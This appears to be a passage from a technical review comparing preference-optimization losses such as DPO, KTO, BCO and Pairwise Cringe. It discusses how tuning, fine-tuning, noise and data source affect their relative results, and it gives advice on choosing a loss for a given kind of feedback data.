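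Tuning is the most likely cause of this reversal. Label noise can't explain it, because both studies used the same dataset, and neither can the baseline, because neither version had one. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both losses, which they report worked best for DPO in most settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried lower values, and on UltraFeedback the best for DPO were 0.005 with Mistral, 0.003 with the 8B Llama and 0.01 with the 3B Llama. If those results carry over, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept DPO too close to its reference model. Jung and colleagues also fixed $\beta$ at 0.1, so their DPO runs on UltraFeedback may have had the same problem. But 0.1 isn't always too high, since it was the best value for DPO on mathematics with the 7B Qwen.

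The tuning may also have put KTO at a disadvantage. Ethayarajh and colleagues mostly trained it with DPO's default learning rate, although they found that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times higher. They recommend starting at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is five times the highest rate that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried for APO-Zero. But APO-Zero did best at the lowest rate they tried, so a higher one might not have helped in their setup. A direct comparison of DPO and full KTO, with both settings tuned widely for each, would resolve more of the disagreement than another new loss would.

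The studies also differ in their use of supervised fine-tuning, which accounts for some of the remaining results. KTO's clearest wins over DPO on Llama came without it, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues' main comparison of the eight losses started from fine-tuned models. Their models needed only about 10% of UltraChat for fine-tuning to reach at least 95% of their final AlpacaEval 2 score. For a developer who can do that much fine-tuning, KTO's advantage without it is little reason to choose KTO over DPO.

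Noise could still matter in other datasets. Because KTO learns little from examples the model gets badly wrong, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect it to do better than DPO when preferences are noisy and worse when they are consistent. This prediction is plausible. A proper test would add known amounts of noise to one dataset and tune both losses at each level.

Scale seems to affect whether the two kinds of objective perform differently. Both teams found little difference among their weaker models and larger differences among some of the stronger ones, but they disagreed on which kind performed better.

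The source of the responses may matter more than the form of the labels. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) trained Llama3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions with DPO, KTO and GRPO. For all three, training on responses from the current model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those from a fixed dataset. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison on AlpacaEval 2 at 8B, the pairwise average was 1.23 times the binary-feedback average. The benchmarks differ, so these ratios are only roughly comparable.

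*Humanline* shares two of its three authors with KTO, and its explanation again draws on prospect theory. People overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, and Liu and colleagues argue that a model should learn from responses in the proportions that people perceive. Freshly generated responses come closer to those proportions than most fixed datasets do. Their method modifies an existing loss by regularly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and by limiting how far each token's probability ratio can affect the loss. With these changes, offline training matched online training, provided the reference model already gave the fixed responses fairly high probability.

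The same two changes apply to DPO and to KTO, so the benefit doesn't depend on having pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their conclusions to fixed sets of pairs and don't claim that pairwise losses still perform better when the model generates new responses during training.

### Where Pairwise Cringe fits

Pairwise Cringe belongs to neither group, so results from either group don't transfer to it directly. Its gate depends only on the margin, so an equal shift in both responses' log-probabilities leaves the gate unchanged but changes the cross-entropy inside the binary loss. Suppose the gate is 0.5 and the binary loss is 120, for a total loss of 60. If both log-probabilities rise by 10, the gate stays at 0.5, while the cross-entropy on the preferred response falls by 10 and the total loss falls to about 55.

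Pairwise Cringe always rewards raising both responses' scores together, whereas binary cross-entropy rewards raising them when both are too low and lowering them when both are too high. Always rewarding a rise helps when the preferred response is worth imitating, but it does harm when the judge has merely picked the less dangerous of two bad answers.

The way the code computes log-probabilities affects how strongly the loss depends on the shift. In the earlier example, which used sums, the loss pushed the preferred response up with a coefficient of 3.5 and the rejected one down with a coefficient of 3.0. These are nearly equal, as in a pairwise loss. With averages over 100 tokens and two equally likely responses, the coefficients are about 0.29 and 0.02, so the loss is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. Gorbatovski and colleagues' results are therefore more relevant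 to the version with sums, which the 2023 experiments probably used.

Those experiments fit the broader pattern. Pairwise Cringe clearly outperformed Binary Cringe on instruction following and nearly tied with it on the easier task of avoiding repetition. But shift invariance can't fully explain that lead, because Pairwise Cringe isn't fully invariant.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also trained a fine-tuned 8B Llama on UltraFeedback using ORPO's pairwise term, with and without extra cross-entropy on the preferred response. Adding cross-entropy lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.1% to 13.4%. With ASFT, it lowered the score from 16.4% to 11.4%. Pang and colleagues had found the opposite on mathematics, where adding cross-entropy to DPO raised accuracy considerably. The model itself had written the preferred solutions in that case, whereas UltraFeedback's responses came from other models and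 the Llama had already been fine-tuned on the preferred ones. AlpacaFarm's pairs are closer to the mathematics case, since the fine-tuned model wrote both responses. Pairwise Cringe may therefore be riskier on a public dataset of other models' answers than its AlpacaFarm results suggest.

### Choosing a loss by the data

A pairwise loss is the better default for a developer who has only preference pairs, at least for offline training that starts from a fine-tuned model. The choice hardly matters on easy tasks. Searching $\beta$ over at least two orders of magnitude before comparing losses is worthwhile, since a poor setting can reverse their ranking. Splitting the pairs into separate binary examples for KTO or BCO makes more sense when many annotators contradict one another, or when the developer wants to skip fine-tuning.

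A developer who has only good/bad labels needs a binary-feedback objective, and the choice depends mainly on how the good and bad examples differ. If one kind is much rarer, KTO's weights can compensate. If they come from different kinds of prompt, BCO's prompt weighting matters. Jung and colleagues tested the second case by drawing good examples mostly from one set of tasks and bad ones mostly from another, and varying the share of prompts that had both. On the tasks that supplied most of the bad examples, KTO and unweighted BCO produced a worse model than fine-tuning alone when that share was 25%. With the weighting, BCO still improved on fine-tuning.

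The weighting has a drawback that these results don't show. If users reject nearly every answer to coding questions, the weights on those answers become tiny, and the model learns little from the feedback on its weakest subject. Collecting some good coding answers, from people or from a stronger model, would address the cause of this problem.

Some developers have both side-by-side comparisons from annotators and thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks from users. They can split the pairs into individually labeled responses and train on all the data with one binary-feedback loss, but this discards the comparisons. Xu and colleagues suggested using Binary Cringe for the labels and Pairwise Cringe for the pairs, which would keep the comparisons. The two losses share the same terms, so they are easy to combine in one training run. The labels could also indicate what quality is acceptable, which the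 pairs don't show. A pairwise loss can't use a vote that "both are bad", but Binary Cringe could treat it as two bad examples.

Xu and colleagues didn't test training on pairs and labels together. As the gate closed on well-ordered pairs, the labels could come to dominate training even if pairs made up most of the data. A useful experiment would give annotators a fixed amount of time and compare models trained on pairs alone, labels alone, and a mixture with both losses.
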